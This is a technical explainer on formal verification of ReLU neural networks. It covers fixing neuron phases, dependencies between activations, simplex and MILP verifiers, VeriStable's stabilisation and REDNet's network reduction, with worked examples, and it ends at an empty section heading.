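# Fixing ReLU phases and deducing dependencies between neuron activations in neural network verification

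## ReLU networks, verification and the phases of neurons

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, not only on tested inputs. Much of the research concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron is therefore either on or off for any input, and an exact proof takes a lot of computation because it is not known beforehand which neurons are on for which inputs.

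Two kinds of deduction reduce this work. If a verifier can prove that a neuron stays in one phase over the whole region, it can replace the ReLU with a linear function. If it can prove that one neuron's phase forces another's, it can skip every case that violates this dependency.

### The network and the query

A feed-forward ReLU network computes its output layer by layer. Write a₀ for the input vector. Layer i multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix Wᵢ, adds a bias vector bᵢ and applies ReLU to each entry:

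zᵢ = Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ,  aᵢ = max(0, zᵢ)

Each entry of zᵢ is the *pre-activation* of one neuron, its weighted sum of inputs plus bias before ReLU is applied. Many networks omit the ReLU in the last layer, but this does not affect what follows.

A verification query consists of an input region, usually a box that gives each input a minimum and a maximum value, and a property that the output must satisfy, written as linear inequalities. The most common example is local robustness, which requires that a classifier's label for an image stay the same whenever each pixel varies by at most ε. Checking every image in the region is infeasible because there are too many. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) note in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that allowing just two values per pixel in a 784-pixel image of a digit gives 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images.

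The verifier returns either a proof that the property holds throughout the region or a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output violates the property. In practice, it searches for a counterexample. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) lists the conditions a counterexample must satisfy: the limits on the inputs, the equation of every layer, the ReLUs, and the negation of the property. If no assignment of values satisfies all of these conditions, the problem is "unsatisfiable" and the property holds. A *complete* verifier reaches one of the two answers if it has enough time, while an incomplete one may return "unknown".

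### Why phases are the difficulty

A ReLU neuron is in its active *phase* when its pre-activation is at least 0, and its output then equals its pre-activation. It is in its inactive phase when its pre-activation is at most 0, and its output is then 0. Both phases apply when the pre-activation is exactly 0, and both give an output of 0.

Suppose the phase of every neuron were known. Applying ReLU in layer i would then amount to multiplying by a diagonal matrix Dᵢ, with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. A two-layer network would compute

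D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂),

which is a single affine map, a matrix times x plus a constant vector. The conditions for those phases to occur are linear inequalities in x as well, since they only fix the signs of the pre-activations. The search for a counterexample becomes a linear program, the problem of optimising a linear function under linear constraints, and solvers handle those in polynomial time.

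Without that knowledge, the verifier faces *configurations*, each of which assigns one phase to every undecided neuron. With n undecided neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ configurations, each with its own linear program. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every query is unlikely to exist. They tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ configurations, a 91-digit number.

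Most phase configurations, however, correspond to no input, and a verifier that can show this with little computation does not have to search them.

### A network with four neurons

The following example network comes from *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the verifier Venus. The network has two inputs, x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [−1, 1], two layers of two neurons, and no biases. The label n11 means both the first neuron of the first layer and its pre-activation, and the other neurons are labelled the same way.

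| Neuron | Pre-activation | Interval bounds | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| n11 | x1 − x2 | [−1, 2] | undecided |
| n12 | −x1 + x2 | [−2, 1] | undecided |
| n21 | ReLU(n11) − ReLU(n12) | [−1, 2] | undecided |
| n22 | ReLU(n11) + ReLU(n12) | [0, 3] | active |

Interval arithmetic computes the bounds by propagating the lowest and highest values through the network one operation at a time. The smallest value of n11 is 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 1 − (−1) = 2. ReLU then turns the range of n11 from [−1, 2] into [0, 2] and the range of n12 from [−2, 1] into [0, 1]. Subtracting the second resulting range from the first gives n21 the range [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2], and adding them gives n22 the range [0, 3].

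Since n22 cannot go below zero, it is a stable neuron, meaning its phase is the same for every input in the region. Conventions differ when the lower bound is exactly zero, as it is here. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts a neuron as active only if its lower bound is strictly above zero, which would leave n22 undecided even though the ReLU never changes its input.

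Three undecided neurons have eight possible configurations, but only two of them matter. Because n12 is always −n11, an input with x1 > x2 makes n11 active, n12 inactive and n21 active, and an input with x1 < x2 reverses all three. On the line x1 = x2, every pre-activation is zero and the labels are arbitrary. A verifier that checked all eight configurations would waste three quarters of its effort on the other six.

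Interval arithmetic ignores this relation between n11 and n12, which makes its bounds looser. It is exact in the first layer because the inputs vary independently, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. From the second layer on, it is not. It gives 3 as the upper bound on n22, which would require n11 to be 2 and n12 to be 1 at once, but the true maximum is 2. Symbolic methods such as DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues) and CROWN (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*) usually give tighter bounds, because they bound each ReLU between two linear functions and trace these back to the inputs before inserting any numbers. Here DeepPoly's upper lines give n22 ≤ 2(n11 + 1)/3 + (n12 + 2)/3. Substituting n12 = −n11 simplifies the right-hand side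 to (n11 + 4)/3, which is at most 2.

### Simplex-based solvers

One family of complete verifiers grew out of satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), where a solver combines a search over logical choices with a specialised procedure for arithmetic. Reluplex, the founding example, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a tentative value for every variable and repairs violated constraints one at a time.

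Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for the pre-activation and one for the output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation. It first repairs the linear constraints. Then it picks a ReLU whose two values do not match and adjusts one of them. This may violate a linear constraint again, so it repeats these steps. It *splits* on a ReLU only after repairing that same ReLU five times, dividing the problem into two subproblems, one that assumes the neuron is active and one that assumes it is inactive. Reluplex delays splitting because many ReLUs never need it. Katz and colleagues often saw that, after splits on about a tenth of the neurons, tighter bounds determined the phases of all the rest.

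Splitting on only ten per cent of 300 neurons can still require many splits. One ACAS Xu property limits the score of the "clear of conflict" advisory when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks, using about 1.5 million splits and four and a half days of computation in total, and timed out on four more.

Marabou began as a re-implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that replaces Reluplex's one-at-a-time repairs with a procedure called DeepSoI, which adds up the current violations of all the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the sum to zero. When the solver has to split, it chooses the neuron with the largest estimated effect on that sum. It also recomputes bounds by the DeepPoly/CROWN analysis at each new search state, so a split on one neuron can fix the phases of others before the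 solver has to consider them.

### Mixed-integer encodings

The other family hands the query to a general optimiser as a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP: a linear program in which some variables may take only the values 0 and 1. Each undecided neuron gets one such variable, δ, for its phase. Let z be the neuron's pre-activation, y its output, and l < 0 < u the bounds on z. Four inequalities, the "big-M" encoding, then express the ReLU exactly:

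- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·δ
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the first gives y = 0. The second then becomes z ≤ 0, and the fourth becomes z ≥ l, which already holds. This is the inactive phase. If δ = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with the second gives y = z. The first then becomes z ≥ 0, and the third is redundant. This is the active phase. For n11, the two inequalities that contain δ are y ≤ 2δ and y ≤ n11 + 1 − δ. A stable neuron needs no δ and is encoded as y = z or y = 0.

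MILP solvers do not begin by trying zeros and ones. They first let δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program, the *relaxation*. Eliminating δ from the last two inequalities gives

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). The relaxation therefore replaces the bent graph of ReLU by a triangle, and the triangle shrinks as l and u move closer to the truth. Tjeng and colleagues measured how much this matters on a classifier of handwritten digits. When they computed the bounds for arbitrary images instead of the small region in the query, the average number of subproblems rose from about 2 to 650, and the average solving time from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

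Even with perfect bounds, the triangle loses precision because it depends only on z and not on the inputs that produced z. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example of a neuron whose pre-activation is x1 + x2 − 1.5, for inputs between 0 and 1. Its bounds are −1.5 and 0.5. At the corner x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the pre-activation is −0.5, so the output is 0. The tightest possible convex relaxation permits only 0 there, while Big-M permits any output up to 0.25.

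Such details have heavily affected which family is faster. In tests by Katz and colleagues, the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three of eight easy ACAS Xu queries and timed out after four hours on the other five, while Reluplex solved all eight. Tjeng and colleagues later used tighter bounds and fewer 0/1 variables, and found their MILP verifier two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image that alters its label.

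### Branch-and-bound

Both families are forms of *branch-and-bound*, which computes a bound for a problem, splits the problem if the bound does not decide it, and repeats this on the subproblems. In verification, the bound is on the margin by which the property holds. If a lower bound on the margin is positive, the subproblem contains no counterexample and the verifier discards it. The search ends if the verifier finds an input with a negative margin, since that input is a counterexample. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex fits this scheme. They also examined splitting the ranges of the inputs instead of the phases of neurons, which works well for networks with few inputs and badly for images.

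The scheme also covers the strongest current tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN placed first among thirteen entrants. The tool combines branch-and-bound with CROWN-style bounds computed on graphics processors, and uses a MILP encoding for smaller networks.

The four-neuron network can illustrate a complete run. Its outputs are y1 = ReLU(n21) and y2 = ReLU(n22), and the property to verify is y2 − y1 < 1.2. The property holds, since the largest difference is 1, at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. Interval bounds give only y2 − y1 ≤ 3. The big-M relaxation lowers the bound to 4/3, which is still too loose to prove the property. It reaches this maximum at x1 = x2, with δ = 1/3 for n11 and δ = 2/3 for n12. Both neurons output 2/3 there in the relaxation, but zero in the real network.

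The verifier now splits on n11. In the inactive half, the output of n11 is 0 and the maximum of the relaxation drops to 1. In the active half, its output is exactly x1 − x2 and the maximum is again 1, even with the old bounds for the other neurons. Both maxima are below 1.2, so the verifier completes the proof with one split, without having to decide the phases of n12 and n21.

Splitting on n21 would not have helped. The false maximum of 4/3 occurs at a point where n21 is exactly 0, which satisfies the condition for either phase. The maximum therefore remains in both halves, and the verifier would have two problems as hard as the original.

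## When a neuron's phase can be fixed

"Stable" can mean that a neuron keeps one phase over the whole region, or that a verifier has proved that it does. A verifier also assumes phases without proof when it splits on neurons. It can drop a neuron's ReLU for the whole problem only if it has proved the neuron's phase.

The four-neuron network has an example of each. Interval arithmetic has already proved n22 active. We can add a neuron n23 with pre-activation 2.5 − ReLU(n11) − ReLU(n12). Since n12 = −n11, the two outputs sum to |x1 − x2|, which is at most 2, so n23 lies between 0.5 and 2.5 and is always active. But interval arithmetic gives it the range [−0.5, 2.5], so a verifier with only those bounds has to treat n23 as *unstable*, the usual term for a neuron whose current bounds allow both phases. DeepPoly bounds the same sum above by 2, which raises n23's lower bound to 0.5 and proves it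 active. No bounds could fix the phase of n11, because it takes both signs. A verifier that splits on n11 and assumes it is inactive is only considering inputs with x1 ≤ x2.

### Why bounds give a one-sided test

*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) shows that deciding whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard. The proof attaches an extra ReLU to a network output that should never be negative. The new neuron is active over the whole region exactly when that property holds, so a fast test for stability could also verify the property quickly.

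For the property y2 − y1 ≤ 1.2 in the four-neuron network, the extra neuron would have pre-activation 1.2 − y2 + y1. This equals 1.2 at x1 = x2 = 0, so the neuron cannot be fixed as inactive. It is therefore stable if and only if the property holds.

The difficulty begins in the second layer, since interval arithmetic is exact in the first. A single second-layer neuron can encode the standard NP-complete problem 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of m clauses. Each clause requires at least one of three literals to be true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Let every variable be an input xⱼ between 0 and 1, and write a negated variable as 1 − xⱼ. For a clause with literals q1, q2 and q3, Katz and colleagues used the expression

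c = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. To discourage values between 0 and 1, let pⱼ = xⱼ − ReLU(2xⱼ − 1), the distance from xⱼ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The neuron to test has pre-activation

z = ½ − Σ(1 − cᵢ) − 3m·Σpⱼ.

If an assignment satisfies every clause, z is ½ at that assignment. Otherwise, z is at most −½ everywhere, because rounding all inputs to 0 or 1 lowers the sum of the cᵢ by at most 3m·Σpⱼ, which the last term already subtracts, and at least one clause has the value 0 after rounding. When every input is ½, z is negative for any formula, so the neuron is unstable exactly when the formula has a solution.

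Verifiers use a sufficient test for whether a neuron's phase is fixed. The neuron is active throughout the input region if the lower bound on its pre-activation is at least 0, and inactive throughout if the upper bound is at most 0. A neuron that fails this test may still be stable, because the bounds may be loose. Proving that a neuron is not stable can take much less computation, because two inputs that give its pre-activation opposite signs are enough. For n11, the inputs (1, −1) and (0, 1) give 2 and −1, so tighter bounds over the full region could not fix its phase.

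### A bound of exactly zero

Zhong and colleagues count a neuron as stable when its pre-activation is never negative or never positive. A bound of exactly 0 is enough, because both phases give the same output at 0. Katz and colleagues use strict inequalities in their rules for fixing phases, but they allow a split only if the lower bound is below 0 and the upper bound is above 0. Reluplex therefore never splits on n22, whose lower bound is 0, whether or not a bound of exactly 0 counts as fixing the phase.

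Strictness does matter for bounds on a neuron's *output*. Every ReLU output is at least 0, so only a positive lower bound shows that the neuron is active.

Rounding errors complicate the boundary case. If a solver computes a lower bound of 0 when the true minimum is −0.000001, replacing the ReLU with the identity changes that neuron's output by at most 0.000001, but later layers can magnify the error.

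### Fixing phases in Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex keeps two variables for each neuron, b for its pre-activation and f for its output. Linear equations connect these to the rest of the network, and the solver can derive new bounds from any of them. If a variable equals a weighted sum of others, its lower bound is at least the sum obtained by replacing each variable that has a positive weight with its lower bound and each that has a negative weight with its upper bound. Katz and colleagues apply this rule throughout the search and check whether the new bounds determine any phases.

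Marabou adds a third variable, a = f − b, which is never negative. An active neuron has a = 0 and an inactive one has f = 0, so fixing a phase means lowering the upper bound of a or f to 0. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) lists the eight bound rules that Marabou uses for ReLUs. These rules give the following tests, where l and u are lower and upper bounds.

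| Known bound | Phase | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| l(b) ≥ 0 | active | the pre-activation is never negative |
| l(f) > 0 | active | an inactive neuron would output 0 |
| u(a) = 0 | active | output and pre-activation are equal |
| u(b) ≤ 0 | inactive | the pre-activation is never positive |
| u(f) = 0 | inactive | a positive pre-activation would give a positive output |
| l(a) > 0 | inactive | the output exceeds the pre-activation only when that is negative |

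Fixing a neuron's phase replaces its ReLU, with input b and output f, by f = b and b ≥ 0 in the active phase, or by f = 0 and b ≤ 0 in the inactive phase. The tests on b mostly use information propagated forward from the inputs, while the tests on f make it possible to fix phases using the property being verified.

The phase rules can prove the property y2 − y1 < 1.2 without a split, which the big-M relaxation could not do. We write f11 and f12 for the outputs of n11 and n12, and suppose there is a counterexample, so that y2 − y1 ≥ 1.2.

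1. Since n22 is active, y2 = f11 + f12. Also y1 ≥ n21 = f11 − f12. Subtracting gives y2 − y1 ≤ 2f12, so f12 ≥ 0.6.
2. A positive output means that n12 is active, so n12 = f12 ≥ 0.6.
3. Then n11 = −n12 ≤ −0.6, so n11 is inactive and f11 = 0.
4. Now n21 = −f12 ≤ −0.6, so n21 is inactive and y1 = 0.
5. Since n12 is at most 1, y2 = f12 ≤ 1. The difference y2 − y1 is then at most 1, a contradiction.

The linear relaxation cannot reproduce this argument because step 2 goes from the output being positive to the output being equal to the pre-activation, which no combination of linear inequalities can do. The proof-producing version of Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) therefore records such deductions as separate lemmas, each with the rule that justifies it.

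A real solver finds step 1 only if it examines the right combination of equations. Examining all the equations after every simplex step would be slow, so the Reluplex implementation tightens bounds for one variable at each simplex step and for all equations once every few thousand steps.

The phases in this proof are also not stable over the input region. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, n12 is −2, so it is inactive. The solver has shown only that n12 would be active in any counterexample, which is enough for this query but does not carry over to another property of the same network. Zhong and colleagues want a smaller network that behaves identically on the whole region, so they exclude bounding methods that use output constraints or split assumptions.

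### Which phases survive backtracking

A phase that the solver fixes at the root, before any split, holds in every subproblem. Marabou looks for such phases in preprocessing, where it passes bounds back and forth across all constraints and removes each ReLU that has become linear. This pass had sometimes been a bottleneck, and Wu and colleagues made it about 60 times faster in version 2.0.

After a split, a newly fixed phase may depend on the assumption that created the subproblem. Suppose the property to prove in the four-neuron network is y1 < 1.5. It is false, since x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 give y1 = 2. The solver splits on n11 and starts with the inactive half, where n12 = −n11 is at least 0. It fixes n12 as active, finds that y1 = 0 and correctly discards the half. If it then moved to the other half without undoing the phase of n12, both n11 and −n11 would have to be at least 0. Only the line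 x1 = x2 would remain, where y1 is again 0, so the solver would wrongly report that the property holds.

Marabou 2.0 avoids this by storing bounds and phases in data structures that return to their earlier state when the search backtracks. This takes little computation because the auxiliary variables let Marabou assume a phase by changing only a bound, without adding an equation. Wu and colleagues measured that this change cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

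A phase found deep in the search can still be permanent, depending on which assumptions the deduction used. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false assignments satisfying a logical formula. When PICID refutes a subproblem, it traces the contradiction back to the bounds that caused it and keeps only the split assumptions those bounds depend on. In the paper's small example, assuming that one neuron is active leads to a contradiction without any other assumption, so the solver can record that neuron as inactive for the rest of the search. A solver can also use this tracing to decide how far to backtrack. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, so Reluplex can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once.

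### Looking for stable neurons inside a subproblem

Each split shrinks the set of inputs, so a neuron that is unstable at the root may be stable further down. Ordinary bound propagation finds some of these neurons with little computation. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked whether it is worth using an optimiser to search for more. Their verifier, VeriStable, extends NeuralSAT, which represents each neuron's phase as a true/false variable and searches over these variables as a SAT solver would.

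At selected points in the search, VeriStable runs a procedure called Stabilize:

1. It builds a MILP from the network, the property and the phases assigned so far.
2. It sorts the neurons without an assigned phase, placing those with a bound close to 0 first, and selects the first k.
3. For each selected neuron, in parallel, it uses Gurobi to tighten the bound nearer to 0. If that bound reaches 0, the neuron is stable.
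4. If not, it tightens the other bound as well.

A neuron with bounds of −0.1 and 3, for example, is a good candidate because raising its lower bound by just 0.1 would fix it as active. The program is easier to solve than an encoding of the whole query because the phases already assigned leave fewer 0/1 choices. If Gurobi cannot solve it, VeriStable continues the search without the improved bounds.

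Duong and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network of their own, with two inputs, two layers of two neurons each, and two outputs. The first-layer neurons are p and q, and the second-layer neurons are r and s. The property to prove is that the first output exceeds the second. The verifier proves it when its lower bound on the first output minus the second is positive.

| Quantity | Bounds from propagation | After linear programming |
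|---|---|---|
| p | [−2.1, 0.5] | unchanged |
| q | [−0.6, 1.2] | unchanged |
| r | [−0.42, 0.16] | [−0.3, 0.09] |
| s | [−0.16, 0.9] | [0, 0.9] |
| lower bound on the output difference | −0.1663 | −0.0942 |

The new lower bound is again exactly 0, which fixes s as active. This reduces the possible configurations from 16 to 8 but does not complete the proof, so VeriStable splits on q. With q inactive, the lower bound on the difference is 0.0001, and that half is finished. With q active, the lower bound remains −0.0941, and that half needs further splits. Stabilize finds no other stable neuron at this stage, so the example is more useful for showing how the method works than how much it helps.

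### How much stabilisation helped

To measure the benefit, Duong and colleagues needed problems that require a long search. They generated 38 digit classifiers of varying shape and paired each with 16 robustness properties. They then removed every one of these 608 problems that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB, another leading verifier, could solve within 200 seconds. No verifier could solve 39 of the remaining 90, and the experiment used the other 51. Each run had a limit of 900 seconds, and unsolved problems count as 900 seconds in the averages.

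| Configuration | Solved, of 51 | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT, the baseline | 4 | 867 |
| Stabilisation | 6 | 833 |
| Parallel search | 14 | 713 |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| Parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 |
| All three | 48 | 330 |

Stabilisation adds only two solved problems on its own, but 24 when combined with parallel search. Duong and colleagues attribute the difference to stable neurons making the search tree narrower. VeriStable processes many subproblems at once, so each batch then covers a larger share of the tree. Adding restarts, which abandon a search that is going badly but keep what the solver has learned, solves ten more problems.

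Stabilize fixes few neurons on average, although the number varies widely, and it takes up a noticeable part of the running time. It works best early in the search, partly because it tries the easiest candidates first. Fixing a phase early also reduces the work most, because every subproblem below inherits it. We cannot tell from the ablation how much of the gain comes from fixed phases, because Stabilize also returns tighter bounds for neurons that stay unstable, which improve every later estimate.

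The method improved NeuralSAT considerably, but the evidence that it surpassed α,β-CROWN, the strongest competitor, comes mainly from a benchmark that excluded the problems α,β-CROWN could solve quickly. VeriStable solved 48 of that benchmark's 51 problems, and α,β-CROWN solved 40. On the study's four other benchmark groups, the two tools each proved 392 properties, while the original NeuralSAT proved 367.

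### Stabilisation in NeuralSAT since 2024

The developers soon moved all three additions into NeuralSAT and credited them with significantly improving their entry in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), where the tool came second. In *NeuralSAT*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer describe stabilisation as an independent function of fewer than 100 lines that the main search calls, which suggests that other phase-splitting verifiers could adopt it without much work.

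NeuralSAT's later gains came from techniques other than stabilisation. A new way of handling networks with many outputs raised the share of problems solved on the Tiny ImageNet image benchmark from 72.5 to 91 per cent, and sending small networks directly to a MILP solver helped on a set of language-processing problems. The team's tool description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) doesn't mention stabilisation, and neither does its description for 2026, when Ladner and colleagues ranked NeuralSAT fourth of thirteen. NeuralSAT's documentation lists Stabilize as part of the tool, but its results for the method are from the 2024 ablation.

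## Simplifying the network after phases are fixed

After fixing a neuron's phase, a verifier can delete different things depending on whether it represents the problem as a network, as simplex equations or as a MILP.

### Deleting fixed neurons

In a network, an inactive neuron contributes nothing to later layers. The verifier deletes it with all its edges, which removes one row of Wᵢ, one entry of bᵢ and one column of Wᵢ₊₁. An active neuron passes on its pre-activation unchanged, so the neurons after it can absorb its formula. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, give the substitution. Suppose an active neuron computes v = b + Σcⱼxⱼ, and a neuron that it feeds has pre-activation u = d + c·v + (other terms). Then

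u = (d + c·b) + Σ c·cⱼxⱼ + (other terms),

which no longer contains v. After the same substitution in every neuron that v feeds, v has no outgoing edges and the verifier can delete it.

In a simplex solver, fixing a neuron's phase reduces the number of variables. If Marabou fixes n22 in the four-neuron network as active, the auxiliary variable a22 is always 0 and the output f22 always equals the pre-activation b22. The preprocessor that Wu and colleagues describe eliminates constants and merges equal variables, so one of the three variables remains and the ReLU constraint disappears. This renumbers the other variables, so Marabou needs to keep a map from old numbers to new ones to report a counterexample in terms of the original network.

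In a MILP, the big-M encoding of all four neurons would need four 0/1 variables and 16 inequalities. Fixing n22 as active replaces its 0/1 variable and four inequalities with the equation y2 = f11 + f12, which leaves three 0/1 variables and 12 inequalities. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) mentions a variant that keeps the variables in the program and only fixes their values, with δ = 1 for an active neuron. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* that solving time typically grows exponentially with the number of free 0/1 variables, so reducing that number matters a great deal.

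These simplifications assume that the phase follows from the input region. If the verifier only assumed the phase in a split, the sign of the pre-activation further restricts the inputs, and the verifier has to keep it as a constraint. Suppose it splits on n11, takes the inactive case and deletes n11 without keeping the constraint x1 − x2 ≤ 0. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the smaller network outputs y2 = 0 while the original network outputs 2, so the verifier could report a counterexample that does not exist.

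### Merging active neurons in REDNet

An active neuron usually shares its layer with unstable neurons that have to stay, so substituting it out creates edges that skip the layer. Simplex equations and MILPs can express such edges easily, but many verifiers accept only networks in which each layer takes its input from the one directly before it. REDNet, the reduction method of Zhong and colleagues, keeps the layers intact by merging the active neurons into a smaller group.

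Take a layer of m neurons that receives a vector v of q values and feeds a layer of n neurons. Let M1 (m rows, q columns) and B1 be its weights and biases, and M2 (n rows, m columns) and B2 those of the next layer. The next layer's pre-activations are

M2·ReLU(M1·v + B1) + B2.

Number the neurons so that the first k are active. M1[0:k,:] denotes the first k rows of M1, and M2[:,0:k] the first k columns of M2. The ReLUs of the active neurons change nothing, so together these neurons contribute M′v + B′ to the next layer, where

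M′ = M2[:,0:k]·M1[0:k,:]  and  B′ = M2[:,0:k]·B1[0:k].

The matrix M′ has n rows and q columns, however large k is. REDNet deletes the k active neurons and adds n new ones to the same layer, one for each neuron in the next layer. Each new neuron computes one entry of M′v and passes it with weight 1 to the corresponding neuron in the next layer, so the weight matrix between the new neurons and the next layer is the identity.

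The new neurons still have ReLUs, which would turn any negative entry of M′v into 0. REDNet prevents this with a *bias shift*. It computes bounds on M′v over the input region, adds a vector B large enough to make M′v + B non-negative, and subtracts B again in the next layer's bias. The layer ends up with m − k + n neurons, so it shrinks only if k is larger than n.

### A worked reduction

Zhong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network with inputs x1 and x2, both in [−1, 1], and one hidden layer of five neurons.

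| Pre-activation | Formula | Bounds | Phase | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | −x1 − x2 − 2 | [−4, 0] | inactive | x8 |
| x4 | x1 + x2 + 3 | [1, 5] | active | x9 |
| x5 | x1 − x2 + 2 | [0, 4] | active | x10 |
| x6 | x1 + x2 + 2 | [0, 4] | active | x11 |
| x7 | −x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | undecided | x12 |

The outputs are y1 = x8 − x9 + x10 + x11 − x12 and y2 = x8 + x9 + x10 + x11 + x12. Since x8 is always 0, it can be removed from both equations.

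For the three active neurons, M2[:,0:k] has the rows (−1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and M1[0:k,:] has the rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). Their product M′ has the rows (1, −1) and (3, 1). The biases 3, 2 and 2 combine to B′ = (1, 7). Bypassing the active neurons therefore gives

y1 = x1 − x2 + 1 − x12
y2 = 3x1 + x2 + 7 + x12.

To restore the layered form, REDNet introduces two merged neurons, m1 for the part x1 − x2 + 1 and m2 for the part 3x1 + x2 + 7. The second lies between 3 and 11 and needs no further shift. The first lies between −1 and 3, so its ReLU would sometimes cut it off. Raising its bias by 1 gives m1 = x1 − x2 + 2, which lies between 0 and 4, and the output layer subtracts the 1 again:

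y1 = ReLU(m1) − x12 − 1
y2 = ReLU(m2) + x12.

The hidden layer has shrunk from five neurons to three.

Merging can also tighten loose bounds. Interval arithmetic on the original network adds the separate ranges of −x9, x10 and x11, which bounds their sum between −5 and 7. In merged form, the same sum is x1 − x2 + 1, and interval arithmetic finds the exact range of −1 to 3. Merging helps symbolic methods such as CROWN less, since they already trace active neurons back to the inputs.

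The shift depends on bounds for the region. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives a variant that does not, for layers whose incoming values are never negative. The variant adds the same non-negative combination of those values to every merged neuron and subtracts it through one extra neuron. If x1 and x2 were both non-negative, three neurons computing x1, 3x1 + 2x2 and x2 could represent the matrix M′ above, since the first minus the third is x1 − x2 and the second minus the third is 3x1 + x2. This needs n + 1 neurons instead of n, but the merged neurons remain active however large the incoming values become.

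### Agreement inside the region and failure outside it

The reduced network computes the same outputs as the original for every input in the region. To prove this for one layer, split the next layer's pre-activations into the contribution of the k active neurons and that of the rest:

M2[:,0:k]·ReLU(M1[0:k,:]·v + B1[0:k]) + M2[:,k:m]·ReLU(M1[k:m,:]·v + B1[k:m]) + B2.

1. For any input in the region, the first k pre-activations are non-negative. The first ReLU is therefore the identity, and the first term equals M′v + B′.
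2. In the reduced network, the merged neurons and the corrected bias contribute ReLU(M′v + B) − B + B′. By the choice of B, the argument of this ReLU is non-negative, so the contribution is again M′v + B′.
3. The reduction leaves the second term and B2 alone, apart from deleting inactive neurons, which output 0 throughout the region.

All later layers therefore receive the same values as before. Repeating the step for other layers also preserves the outputs.

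Steps 1 and 2 both rely on the bounds, so the proof covers only inputs inside the region. In the example, x1 = x2 = −2 gives pre-activations x3 to x7 of 2, −1, 2, −2 and 0. The neuron that REDNet deleted as inactive is now active, and two of the three that it treated as active are inactive. The original network outputs y1 = 4 and y2 = 4, while the reduced one outputs y1 = 1 and y2 = 0. The two networks can still agree outside the region. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, every fixed neuron has its assumed phase, and both networks output y1 = 3 and y2 = 13.

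A reduced network applies only to the query it was built for. In robustness verification, each image has its own input region, so the network must be reduced separately for each one.

### Why the reduction runs backwards

The order in which layers are simplified does not affect correctness, but it greatly affects the size of the simplified network, because the number of merged neurons equals the width of the next layer. Zhong and colleagues start with the last hidden layer because a classifier often has only about ten outputs.

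For example, a network might have three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, each with 900 active and 100 unstable neurons, followed by 10 outputs. REDNet works backwards, first replacing the 900 active neurons of the third layer with 10, which leaves 110. The second layer now feeds only 110 neurons, so it shrinks to 100 + 110 = 210, and the first shrinks to 100 + 210 = 310. The total falls from 3,000 to 630. A single pass from the front would only reduce it to 2,110, because merging in the first or second layer would replace 900 neurons with 1,000, so only the third layer would shrink.

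When merging makes a layer smaller, it leaves one neuron for each network output and one for each unstable neuron in that layer or a later one, so the early layers of a deep network shrink least.

Simplifying the network doesn't change the number of unstable neurons, so a verifier that already recognises stable neurons still has as many phases to decide. It benefits from smaller matrices and fewer constraints, but how much depends on the bounding method. DeepPoly's running time, for example, depends on the cube of the number of neurons in a layer. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the reduced networks had on average about a tenth as many ReLU neurons as the originals.

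### Costs of rebuilding the network

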